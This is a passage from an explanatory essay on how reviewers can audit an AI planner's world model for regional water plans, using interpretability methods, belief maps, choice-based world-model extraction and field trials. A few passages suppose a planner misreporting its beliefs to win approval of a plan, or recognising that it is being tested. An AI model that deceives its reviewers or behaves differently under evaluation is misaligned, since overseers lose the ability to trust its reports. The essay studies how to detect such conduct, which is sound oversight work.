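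The descriptions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, so they may omit a mechanism. A description that helps to rebuild an activation can also contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Reviewers could therefore put some trust in repeated references to groundwater, but much less in a statement that 15 units will come from wells.

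The method has helped to find a cause that was not apparent from the model's behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Reviewers of Plan B similarly need a hypothesis that they wouldn't have thought of and can confirm without relying on the activations. Anthropic's researchers could confirm theirs because they had the training data.

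Editing a description is one way to test it. In the description of the planned "rabbit" rhyme in Opus 4.6, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and pushed the model's own activations in the direction of the difference. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

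Reviewers could run the withdrawal test by editing the planner's activations so that it believes water can't reach the aquifer, instead of telling it to assume so. The planner would then have no instruction to recognise as a test. At the present success rate of such edits, though, reviewers would learn little if the planner kept Plan A. The descriptions of activations may be more useful for checking an ordinary withdrawal test. They mention evaluation more often when a model is being evaluated, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic, so reviewers could give less weight to tests that the planner seemed to have recognised.

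### A network that learns only values

All these methods assume that the activations contain the intermediate steps, but they may not. MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, plans with a learned model of its game. Its developers trained that model to predict rewards, the value of a position and the program's own choice of move, but not what the board would look like. This training doesn't require the model's internal states to correspond to real positions. A water planner trained in the same way might predict a benefit of 20 units directly from soil type and flooded area, without representing the aquifer.

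A network trained this way can skip the steps, but it doesn't have to. Nobody trained the Sokoban network to predict where boxes would go, yet it came to represent their routes, presumably because it needed them to solve the puzzles. AlphaZero provides a little more evidence. One branch of its network reduces a position to a single number, its value. Schut and colleagues' vectors for chess pieces were 99 percent accurate just before this branch, and 98 and 95 percent accurate in two layers within it. The branch therefore kept most of the information about the pieces, but AlphaZero receives that information as input. The figures don't show whether the branch represents future positions, which would be the equivalent of next summer's aquifer.

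Reviewers can't work out the steps from the value alone. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this with a small example in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. An agent first moves up or down, then makes a second choice. Whichever way it starts, the best second choice earns a reward of 2. A correct estimate of the starting position's value is therefore 2, whether the agent expects to go up or down. Similarly, a planner that values Plan A at 20 units might expect the water to come from the wells or from the backup contract with the neighbouring region.

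Yau and colleagues conclude that developers have to record the expected outcomes while the agent is learning. Their proof covers attempts to recover those outcomes from the values, so it doesn't rule out finding them in the activations of a network that happens to represent them, as the Sokoban network does.

### Recording expected outcomes during training

Their proposal is to keep a second set of estimates alongside the values. In a common form of trial-and-error learning, an agent stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. When it receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it updates this value by

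*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *a*′ is the best next action, α is the size of the adjustment, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Yau and colleagues add a *belief map*, *H*, which counts the states and actions the agent expects to pass through. It follows the same rule:

*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α[1(*s*, *a*) + γ*H*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*)],

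where 1(*s*, *a*) adds one visit to the current state and action. Because the two rules match, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's value, provided that both sets of estimates start at zero.

Suppose a planner gets a reward of 20 for closing the summer gap and nothing for a shortage, with no discount for delay. One planner assigns probability 0.7 to the wells closing the gap, 0.1 to the contract closing it, and 0.2 to a shortage. Its value for Plan A is 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 16. Another planner swaps the probabilities for the wells and the contract, and also gets a value of 16. Their belief maps differ, so reviewers could see which planner was relying on recharge.

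A belief map can also expose a mistaken expectation. In blackjack, a player whose cards total more than 21 "goes bust" and loses. Yau and colleagues trained one agent on too little experience, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it expected to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did. Simulating the game forward would have shown the likely outcomes but not the agent's learned expectations.

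The map matches the value exactly only when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Large neural networks start from random weights, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though the researchers report that the method still worked well in blackjack and two other simple tasks. A belief map also adds up visits without keeping their order or the links between them, and it can count only states that the developers' description distinguishes. If that description includes metered use but not private pumping, the belief map for Plan B will omit the wells, just as the simulator does.

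When a map does include the wells, it doesn't show whether the plan needed them. The map records everything the agent expects, including side effects, although Yau and colleagues call these "intended outcomes". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a way to separate intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too.

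Suppose a planner's goal is to cut metered use to 80, and its alternative to Plan B is a repair programme that saves 5 units. If the programme were also guaranteed to move 15 units to private wells, metered use would fall to 80 and the programme would be as good as Plan B. By this definition, the planner intended the switch to private wells. If the programme were guaranteed only to lower the aquifer by 15 units, metered use would stay at 95, so the planner foresaw the fall in the aquifer but did not intend it.

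### When several readings fit

Reviewers could read the same activations in more than one way. The Jacobian lens has more word vectors than the activations have dimensions, so many different combinations of words add up to the same activation. For example, if activations had only two dimensions and the vectors for "price", "wells" and "drought" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an activation of (1, 1) could equally be read as "price" plus "wells" or as "drought" alone. The researchers therefore look for a combination of a few words, typically no more than 25. That makes the result easier to read, but in this example it would favour "drought", even if the planner was relying on the effect of price on wells.

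Probes have a similar weakness. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work in which different sets of examples of the same concept led to inconsistent conclusions. If reviewers trained a probe for private pumping mostly on dry years, it might respond to dryness. The model that writes decoded sentences samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time.

Competing interpretations are easier to separate when they predict different results from an edit. In the spider experiment, swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which indicates that the model used the animal before it had worked out the answer. The alternative explanation was that the "spider" vector already contained some of the vector for "8", so the animal swap simply replaced one answer with another. In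 that case, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Reviewers who couldn't decide between "drought" and "price plus wells" could use the same approach. They would edit the planner's activations to represent groundwater as out of reach, keep the representation of the weather unchanged, and see how its forecast for Plan B changed. If the planner was relying on wells, its forecast of metered use should rise from 80 towards 95. If it was relying on drought, the forecast should hardly move. They should also repeat the edit with random vectors of the same size, as in the Sokoban study. This requires access to the planner's internals. If the developer refuses access, the reviewers can still study which plans the planner chooses.

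## Inferring the planner's world model from its choices

A planner's choices can reveal the probabilities it acts on, even if it explains nothing and its developer keeps the weights private. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They also gave a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices alone.

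### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *p*, and an agent can get from any state to any other. For the dry region, *s* might be "December, fields dry, aquifer low", *a* might be flooding the fields, and *s*′ might be "March, aquifer high". A world model here is a table with an estimate of *p* for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s*′.

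A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It assumes nothing about the agent's internal design or training.

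### A choice that reveals a probability

To estimate *p*, reviewers give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Either way, it must take action *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times, returning to *s* between tries. If its first move is *a*, it succeeds only if outcome *s*′ follows at most *k* times; if its first move is some other action *b*, it succeeds only if *s*′ follows more than *k* times. Its first move therefore shows which result it considers more likely.

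The goal has no deadline, and a competent agent can always get back to *s* eventually. Its chance of success therefore depends only on *p*, and the number of times *s*′ follows, *X*, has a binomial distribution:

Pr(*X* ≤ *k*) = the sum, for *r* from 0 to *k*, of [*n*! / (*r*!(*n* − *r*)!)] × *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

Reviewers repeat the query with larger and larger values of *k* until the agent switches from choosing "more than *k*" to choosing "at most *k*". A perfect agent switches at the median of the distribution, which is always within 1 of *np*. For example, if *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10, a perfect agent switches at *k* = 3.

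| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | A perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 4 |

The agent switches at *k* = 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. The exact match with *p* is partly luck, because a perfect agent would switch at 3 for any *p* between about 0.26 and 0.35. The published algorithm subtracts half a success before dividing, which gives 0.25, but the difference shrinks as *n* grows. Reviewers need only the agent's first move in each case, so they don't have to carry out the ten floodings.

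An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.1, it still has to switch at 3, because choosing "at most 2" would give it only 62 percent of the best available chance. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for returning to *s* and taking the action and one for the outcome. With the first move, *n* tries make a goal of depth *d* = 2*n* + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

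√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.22 at depth 11, which would leave reviewers unsure whether flooding works one winter in ten or every other winter. At depth 101, the bound is about 0.07, which would be good enough for most ensembles. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take a depth of nearly 4,700.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

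The method needs goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its first action, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each set of desired outcomes. Suppose it wants a high aquifer and prefers flooding the fields to leaving them dry. Flooding might work 90 percent of the time and doing nothing 10 percent, or the two might be equally likely to work, at any probability, with the agent breaking the tie in favour of flooding. Its choices are consistent with both cases. Reviewers who have only a record of which one-year plans a planner preferred face much the same problem.

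### Why the experiment worked

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For *p* = 0.3, the options might be 10 failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.028, and *k* successes in a row. Two successes are more likely, at 0.09, and three are slightly less likely, at 0.027, so the agent switches at *k* = 3. The formula for this version then gives an estimate of *p* of about 0.28.

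The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps through the environment, retraining 10 times for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent violated the theorem's main assumption. Each had no chance of achieving some goals that a perfect agent could have achieved. This counts as a failure rate of 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were still fairly accurate for agents that did well on average.

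The design of the agents probably explains this. Each one built an explicit table of probabilities from its training steps and planned with it. The extraction procedure couldn't see the table, but the agent's answers were always consistent with it. Deeper goals hardly helped with the agents trained on 500 steps because they only gave a more precise reading of an inaccurate table. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model that an agent uses consistently. It is weaker evidence that the procedure would work on a neural network whose world model is implicit in its weights and which may use it inconsistently.

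Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem that fits this case. If an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the same procedure returns that model, even if it is wrong. Reviewers who want to know what the planner expects would use this variant. For example, if the planner has overlooked a layer of clay, its choices would show that it wrongly expects recharge.

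### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Planners built on language models often vary their choices and see only part of their environment, so the original proof doesn't cover them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, so at a failure rate of one half, an agent's choices might contain no information.

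To question a randomising agent, reviewers would put each query many times and note which option it chooses more often. The error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L* / *n*) + 2*L*/(3*n*) + 1/*n*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

The table compares the two guarantees for a probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1.

| Goal depth | Tries | Largest error, consistent agent | Largest error, randomising agent |
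|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, or even none of it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete the required tries. Only the first decision matters, and the agent has to know *p* to make it well. The agent may never learn that it has achieved the goal.

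Inferring a planner's world model from its choices works only if the goals it is given refer to the true state of the environment. If they refer to what the planner observes, it can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. Reviewers of Plan B would therefore learn nothing about the aquifer from goals about meter readings. They would have to use goals about the aquifer itself, and be confident that the planner is good at achieving them even though nobody has been measuring its success.

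The queries can also be simpler than in the original proof. "At most 3 times in 10" covers 176 sequences of success and failure, and "more than 3" covers the other 848. Cifuentes gets a guarantee from goals that compare only two sequences, much like the simplified version in the experiment, and the error shrinks faster with depth.

### Competence on some links and not others

A planner may understand rivers well and households badly, so one failure rate for all goals may be unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this objection for agents that respond consistently to the current state and goal but are imperfect. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse than that rate on some goal, provided reviewers allow deep enough goals. Small shortfalls can add up. An agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each step has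 less than 90 percent of the best possible chance of success after 11 steps.

This means that reviewers can't infer from a planner's general ability that it has an accurate estimate for a particular link, but it doesn't refute the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. The theorem's proof also needs the agent to be competent only on the queries for the probability in question.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They give the agent a series of queries about the transition, work out the range of probabilities that would justify its answers at a given failure rate, and check whether the true probability falls within that range. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check,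 the agent often got stuck in loops.

The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so reviewers can't use it on a link they have never measured, such as the effect of price on private wells. They could use it on links they know well, such as the effect of winter rain on reservoir levels. If a planner failed the check on these links, reviewers would have good reason to distrust its other answers, but passing would not show that it models households accurately.

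Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same choices look good. Reviewers can't tell from choices alone whether the planner is acting well on true beliefs or on false ones.

### Reading values instead of choices

Attempts to recover world models in larger settings have used more than choices. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) start from an agent's values, which are its numerical estimates of how much reward each action will bring. An action's value should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Learning algorithms normally use this rule to find values. Letcher and colleagues instead search for the transition probabilities under which a given set of values satisfies the rule.

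One goal is often not enough to identify a planner's world model. In an earlier example, two planners both valued Plan A at 16, although one expected the water to come mainly from the wells and the other mainly from the backup contract. Suppose a second goal is worth 20 only if the wells supply the water. The first planner, which gives the wells a probability of 0.7, would value Plan A at 14 for this goal, while the second, which gives them 0.1, would value it at 2. When outcomes depend on chance, Letcher and colleagues generally need as many goals as there are states to guarantee a unique answer.

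In practice, far fewer goals were sometimes enough to extract a world model. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed robot arm, using four goals that concerned only its fingertip's position. The agent's value estimates were quite inaccurate, but the world model extracted from them predicted the arm's movements very closely. The researchers then trained new policies using only this model, and these were nearly optimal for goals the agent had never pursued, including reaching a particular speed. If planners resemble this agent, one trained only to reduce metered use might still contain usable predictions about the aquifer.

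They also trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Either the agents had learned the same errors or the extraction method had introduced them. When reviewers question two planners with different goals, agreement between the planners doesn't necessarily mean they are right.

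This approach requires the planner's values, so reviewers can't use it without access to the planner's internals. It also doesn't apply to agents that learn no such values. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large finite environments, and their theory doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. The published tests that use choices alone had even smaller environments, with 20 states in the original experiment and 625 in the maze. None of those tests involved a planner built on a language model.

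### What the queries could reveal about the two plans

Reviewers of Plan B could discover that the simulator is missing a link without having thought of private wells, as long as the aquifer is among the states they ask about. Suppose the planner believes that a higher price lowers the aquifer with probability 0.9. If asked about ten price rises, it would switch to "at most *k*" at *k* = 9. In the simulator, the price never affects the aquifer, so a planner that shared the simulator's assumptions would switch at 0. Reviewers would learn from the difference that something connects the price to the aquifer. To find out whether private wells are responsible, someone would have to think of adding a state that records private pumping.

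The recovered table also leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a state records the aquifer's level and the wells' yield in the same month. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities almost never show which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. Reviewers can reduce this problem by adding interventions to the planner's list of actions, such as the neighbouring town's spring pumping, which earlier distinguished a world model with the link from one without it.

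Rare harms can be missing from the model that reviewers infer. If flooding contaminates drinking wells in 5 percent of winters, the chance of no contamination in ten tries is about 60 percent. A perfect planner would therefore choose "at most 0", and the reviewers would estimate the probability as zero, which is the same mistake as leaving the link out of the simulator. They would need at least 14 tries to get a nonzero estimate, and 69 for a harm with a probability of 1 percent. An imperfect planner may never have learned about such harms, because it can do well on most goals without knowing about them.

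The proof assumes that the agent can always return to the starting state and try again, so its guarantee doesn't cover irreversible harm, such as an aquifer becoming permanently salty. Reviewers may fear this kind of harm most.

The full table would also be enormous. Ten quantities with five levels each give nearly 10 million states, and about 95 trillion probabilities for each action. Reviewers would have to choose a few transitions, and they would again need to know where to look. Even a complete table wouldn't show which links the planner relied on when it chose Plan A. Reviewers could run the deletion test on the table to see what the plan needs to succeed. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

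Reviewers also have to ask where the planner learned to do well. If its developers trained it in the reviewers' simulator, it learned to do well under the simulator's probabilities, so its choices would reveal those. The queries would then return the table the reviewers already have, with the same links missing.

The method's greatest weakness is that it relies on the planner trying to achieve the goals it is given. Suppose the planner believes that Plan B lowers the aquifer with probability 0.9 but wants the plan approved. It could switch at *k* = 1 instead of 9, and the reviewers would estimate the probability as 0.1. It would then be choosing an option that it believes has about a one in 100 million chance of success, so it would no longer satisfy the theorem's definition of a competent agent. But the reviewers would not see it fail, because nobody will raise the price ten times to test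 it.

Checking the planner's answers for consistency would catch a careless planner. As *k* rises, its answers should switch only once, and the probabilities of the aquifer falling, rising and staying level should add up to about 1. A planner with a coherent false table would still pass both checks. Reviewers could make deception harder by placing the queries among ordinary planning tasks, where the planner has less reason to think it is under review. They can also compare the inferred probabilities with the planner's disclosure. If the planner disclosed that Plan B leaves the aquifer untouched, but its choices imply that the aquifer will probably fall, the reviewers know which claim to investigate.

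## Using the planner to criticise and extend the simulator

Reviewers can also give the planner their simulator and ask what the simulator leaves out. The planner's answer is a claim about the region, so reviewers can check it by measuring something, which they can't do with a claim about the planner's own reasoning. The answer is also usable because the planner has to attach each new link to variables already in the simulator or define a new variable.

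### Finding where the forecasts part

Asking the planner an open question such as "What is wrong with our model?" is likely to produce a long list of faults, most of them harmless. Comparing forecasts, as the outcome-based disclosure rule does, narrows the search.

1. The reviewers give the planner the simulator's variables, its links and the results of past runs.
2. They choose quantities for the planner to forecast, each with a date, including some that have nothing to do with the plan's goal.
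3. They put the quantities in order, causes before effects, and look for the first one where the planner's forecast falls outside the ensemble's range.
4. The planner proposes a link that would explain the difference, and an observation on which the two models disagree.
5. The reviewers make the observation if they can, and add the link to the ensemble.

The first difference matters most because later ones may follow from it. Under Plan A, the planner and the simulator both predict that 40 units of water will stand on the fields in December. For March, the planner predicts 20 extra units in the aquifer, while the simulator shows no change in any run. For July, the planner predicts a supply of 100 and the simulator 80. To test whether one missing link explains both differences, the reviewers put the planner's March figure into the simulator and run it forward. The simulator already lets the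 wells draw on whatever the aquifer holds, so its July supply rises to 100. If supply had stayed at 80, a second link, between the aquifer and the wells, would also be missing.

This comparison shows which variable a missing link affects, but not the cause. The extra 20 units in the aquifer by March could come from the flooded fields, a wet winter or a neighbouring town that stopped pumping. The reviewers can ask the planner to forecast the same winter without the flooding. If the extra 20 units disappear, the planner attributes them to the flooded fields.

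A planner that has the simulator can run it and repeat the result as its own forecast, either to avoid questions or because it defers to the reviewers' model. Reviewers should collect the forecasts from a session that has seen only the names and units of the variables, and share the links and past runs afterwards.

### Measuring the wells under Plan B

Under Plan B, the two forecasts agree on the quantity that the plan is meant to change.

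| Forecast for 18 months after the price rise | Simulator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | 80 | 80 |
| Total use | 80 | 95 |
| Yearly change in the aquifer due to the plan | 0 | −15 |

The reviewers should measure the water level in the wells to find out which model is right, because meter readings can't settle it. They need the result before they approve the plan for the whole region, so they could raise the price in one district first, or look for a town that has already raised its price.

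How much the reviewers can learn from the measurement depends on the size and timing of the effect. Suppose the planner's forecast implies that well levels in the trial district will fall by 30 centimetres, while weather alone changes them with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the reviewers treat any fall of more than 15 centimetres as a sign of private pumping, they will raise a false alarm about 7 percent of the time and miss real pumping equally often. After six months, when perhaps a third of the switching has happened, the expected fall is only 10 centimetres. Even if the reviewers lower the threshold to 5 centimetres, both error rates are about 31 percent.

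Well levels might also drop without any new pumping, because leaking pipes feed the aquifer and households may have responded to the price by repairing leaks. The reviewers could compare neighbourhoods that allow private wells with neighbourhoods that ban them. Repairs would lower the water in both, but private pumping would lower it mainly where wells are allowed. The comparison also removes most of the effect of the weather.

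*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) uses a similar contrast between simulation and reality to find faults in models of fish behaviour. The researchers trained several models on recordings of live fish, let a robot learn in simulation how to interact with the modelled fish, and then tested what it had learned with live guppies. The difference between simulated and real results measured how realistic each model was. Even the best data-driven model left a significant gap, of a kind that is hard to detect by checking a model's fit to recordings. One major discrepancy was that real fish varied more in their behaviour than simulated ones. Reviewers could likewise use a small trial of a plan to test the simulator used to recommend it. The guppy experiment revealed which feature of behaviour the models got wrong, but the researchers still had to work out how to model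 it.

### Adding a proposed link to the ensemble

Reviewers should add a proposed link as a component they can switch off, with a range of possible strengths, and never as settled fact. For Plan A, the shortage in each run becomes

*D* − *W* − *sR*,

where *D*, *W* and *R* are demand, surface supply and recovered recharge, as before, and *s* is 1 if the link is on and 0 if it is off. With a demand of 100, a surface supply of 80 and the link on, the results are:

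| Recovered recharge | Total supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | shortage of 20 |
| 10 | 90 | shortage of 10 |
| 20 | 100 | break-even |
| 30 | 110 | surplus of 10 |

The planner's forecast of 20 units of recharge is exactly the amount Plan A needs to meet demand, so the plan has no margin for error. If reviewers had copied that figure into the simulator as a fact, they would have seen that the plan met demand, but not that losing a single unit of recharge would leave the region short.

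The switch is useful even though a recharge of zero has the same effect, because a computer that samples values between 0 and 30 will almost never pick exactly zero. Without the switch, nearly every run would include some recharge. The switch also lets reviewers compare results with and without the whole link, including its delay and its effect on nitrate.

The reviewers then repeat the search for conditions under which the plan fails. If demand varies between 95 and 105 and surface supply between 75 and 85, the break-even recharge ranges from 10 to 30 units. With values spread evenly over all three ranges, the plan works in a third of the runs if the link is always on, and in a sixth if the link is off in half of them. Both figures depend on the ranges the reviewers chose, so neither is the probability that Plan A will succeed. The search is useful because it shows that recharge must at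 least equal the gap between demand and surface supply. The reviewers now know which quantity to measure and how precisely. A trial that narrowed recharge to between 22 and 28 units would settle the decision for a normal dry year, but a range of 15 to 25 would leave it open.

For Plan B, let *m* be the share of the fall in metered use that moves to private wells. Total use is 80 + 20*m*, and the aquifer loses 20*m* units a year. If the reviewers would accept a loss of 5 units a year, the plan fails when *m* is above 0.25. The planner's estimate of *m* is 0.75. Metered use is 80 in every run, so the search will reveal this threshold only if the reviewers score the aquifer's loss as well as metered use.

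A factor that was held fixed can be decisive once it is varied. Lempert and colleagues report that in RAND's study of terrorism insurance, two of the 17 factors did most to determine whether the federal guarantee saved taxpayers money. They were the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the compensation that government analysts had fixed at zero. Many proposed links will make no such difference, and reviewers can use new runs to find those and set them aside. Even ten links that can each be on or off give 1,024 versions of the simulator, so reviewers would have to sample the combinations.

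### How well language models criticise and build models

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on a capable planner, but researchers have tested parts of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had put in the summaries to mislead them. But the models were better at recognising a bad answer than at criticising it, which suggested that they had relevant knowledge they did not put into words. A planner might likewise forecast a falling aquifer but not mention private wells when asked for criticisms, so the procedure starts with forecasts.

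*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as critics of computer code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. The model caught more bugs than paid contractors did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. Today's models are much stronger, but a programmer can check a reported bug in minutes, whereas reviewers may need a year to check a reported link between price and groundwater.

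False alarms are easier to control when a critic has to express each criticism as a test. In *CriticAL* (2024), Li, Vajipey, Goodman and Fox had a language model examine a statistical model and propose summary statistics that might differ between the model and the data. A program calculated each statistic for the real data and for many datasets simulated from the model, and upheld the criticism only if the real value was improbable under the model. When the researchers deliberately created mismatches, the system reliably found them without reporting false ones. For the water simulator, a critic might propose the correlation between towns' water prices and their well levels. If that correlation were near zero in simulated towns but strongly negative in real ones, the program would uphold the criticism.

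Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose a critic proposes 40 independent statistics and upholds any criticism that would arise by chance 5 percent of the time. Even if the simulator were perfect, the critic would raise two false alarms on average and would have an 87 percent chance of raising at least one. Reviewers can demand stronger evidence for each criticism as the number of tests grows, but they will then miss more of the weaker effects.

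How many false alarms to accept depends on what it costs to check them. A $50,000 survey of wells that could prevent a $5 million mistake is worth doing whenever the chance that the link is real and harmful exceeds 1 in 100. A false link in the ensemble does less damage than one written into the simulator as fact, but if reviewers never check it, they may still reject a good plan because of it.

Evidence on building causal models is more mixed. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified which of two variables causes the other in 97 percent of a standard set of pairs. But the model was told that a link existed and only had to choose its direction, and it may remember textbook pairs from its training. In *From text to map* (2024), Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues used a language model to draw causal loop diagrams from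 written descriptions. System-dynamics modellers use these diagrams to plan a simulation. The language model found about 60 percent of the links and feedback loops in the human modellers' diagrams. If it found each link independently at that rate, it would recover all four links of Plan A only 13 percent of the time.

Proposing an observation and then revising a model in light of it is harder still. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills in ten simulated environments and found that GPT-4o struggled with each. Newer models may do much better, but reviewers should test that on systems whose mechanisms they know before relying on it. They could delete a known link from a copy of their simulator, treat the original as the "region", and count how often the planner finds the missing link and how often it reports links that the original doesn't contain.

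### When a real trial is worth its cost

Existing records can't test every proposed link. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (earlier titled *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*), Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) examine when an operator should collect new data instead. The operator's simulator was accurate when fitted to past data, but the system may have changed since. The operator can follow the simulator's original recommendations, refit it to the results of the operator's current actions, try other actions everywhere, or run a randomised trial on a sample for a fixed period.

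Refitting alone can leave errors in place, a problem Parikh and colleagues call *lock-in*. A model that estimates the effect of each action separately keeps its old estimate for any action that nobody takes. Reviewers who never flood the fields can refit their simulator every year without changing what it predicts about flooding. Their simulator lacked the recharge link from the start, whereas the one in the paper becomes wrong later, but refitting can't correct either one without data on the untried action.

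The loss from lock-in can grow quickly. Suppose leaving the fields dry is worth 10 units a year more than flooding them at first, but each dry year leaves more room in the aquifer and makes flooding worth 1 unit more. The two options are equal after ten years, and nothing on the dry fields reveals it. In an example with this structure, Parikh and colleagues prove that an operator who never tries the other action loses at least

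*G*((*T* + 1 − *T*₀)/2)² − *G*/4

compared with the best fixed schedule, where *G* is the yearly improvement, *T*₀ the time at which the options become equal, and *T* the last year. With the figures above, the loss is at least 30 units by year 20 and 240 by year 40.

Detecting such a change also has an unavoidable cost. If two possible worlds differ only in whether flooding works, they produce identical data until somebody floods a field. The chance of detecting that flooding works therefore can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the chance of running a trial. Reviewers who want to detect that flooding works 80 percent of the time, with false alarms 5 percent of the time, must be at least 75 percent likely to run a trial. If a trial wastes $1 million when flooding doesn't work, they must accept an expected loss of at least $750,000 in that case.

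A planner can help reviewers decide which trials to spend money on, though it can't remove this cost. It may have survey data from elsewhere showing that flooded sandy fields recharge aquifers, which would make flooding a better use of trial money than some other untested action. Reviewers should also ask whether any result would change their decision. If a contract with the neighbouring region is cheaper than flooding no matter how much recharge there is, they have no reason to run the trial.

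Parikh and colleagues compared the options in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The table covers the case in which stocking mistakes were expensive and demand rose at many machines that were already selling out, so the rise did not appear in sales.

| Strategy | Gain over never updating the simulator |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials on some machines | 72% |
| Refitting from current sales | 51% |
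| Trying other orders anywhere, first method | 50% |
| Trying other orders anywhere, second method | 35% |

When demand had not changed, the trials usually lost about 2 percent, close to the simulator's prediction, while the first method of trying other orders lost 87 to 96 percent and the second lost 16 to 30 percent. When mistakes did little harm, no strategy gained more than a few percent. The case for limited trials is therefore strongest when mistakes do serious harm and reviewers don't know whether the simulator is wrong, as with the water plans.

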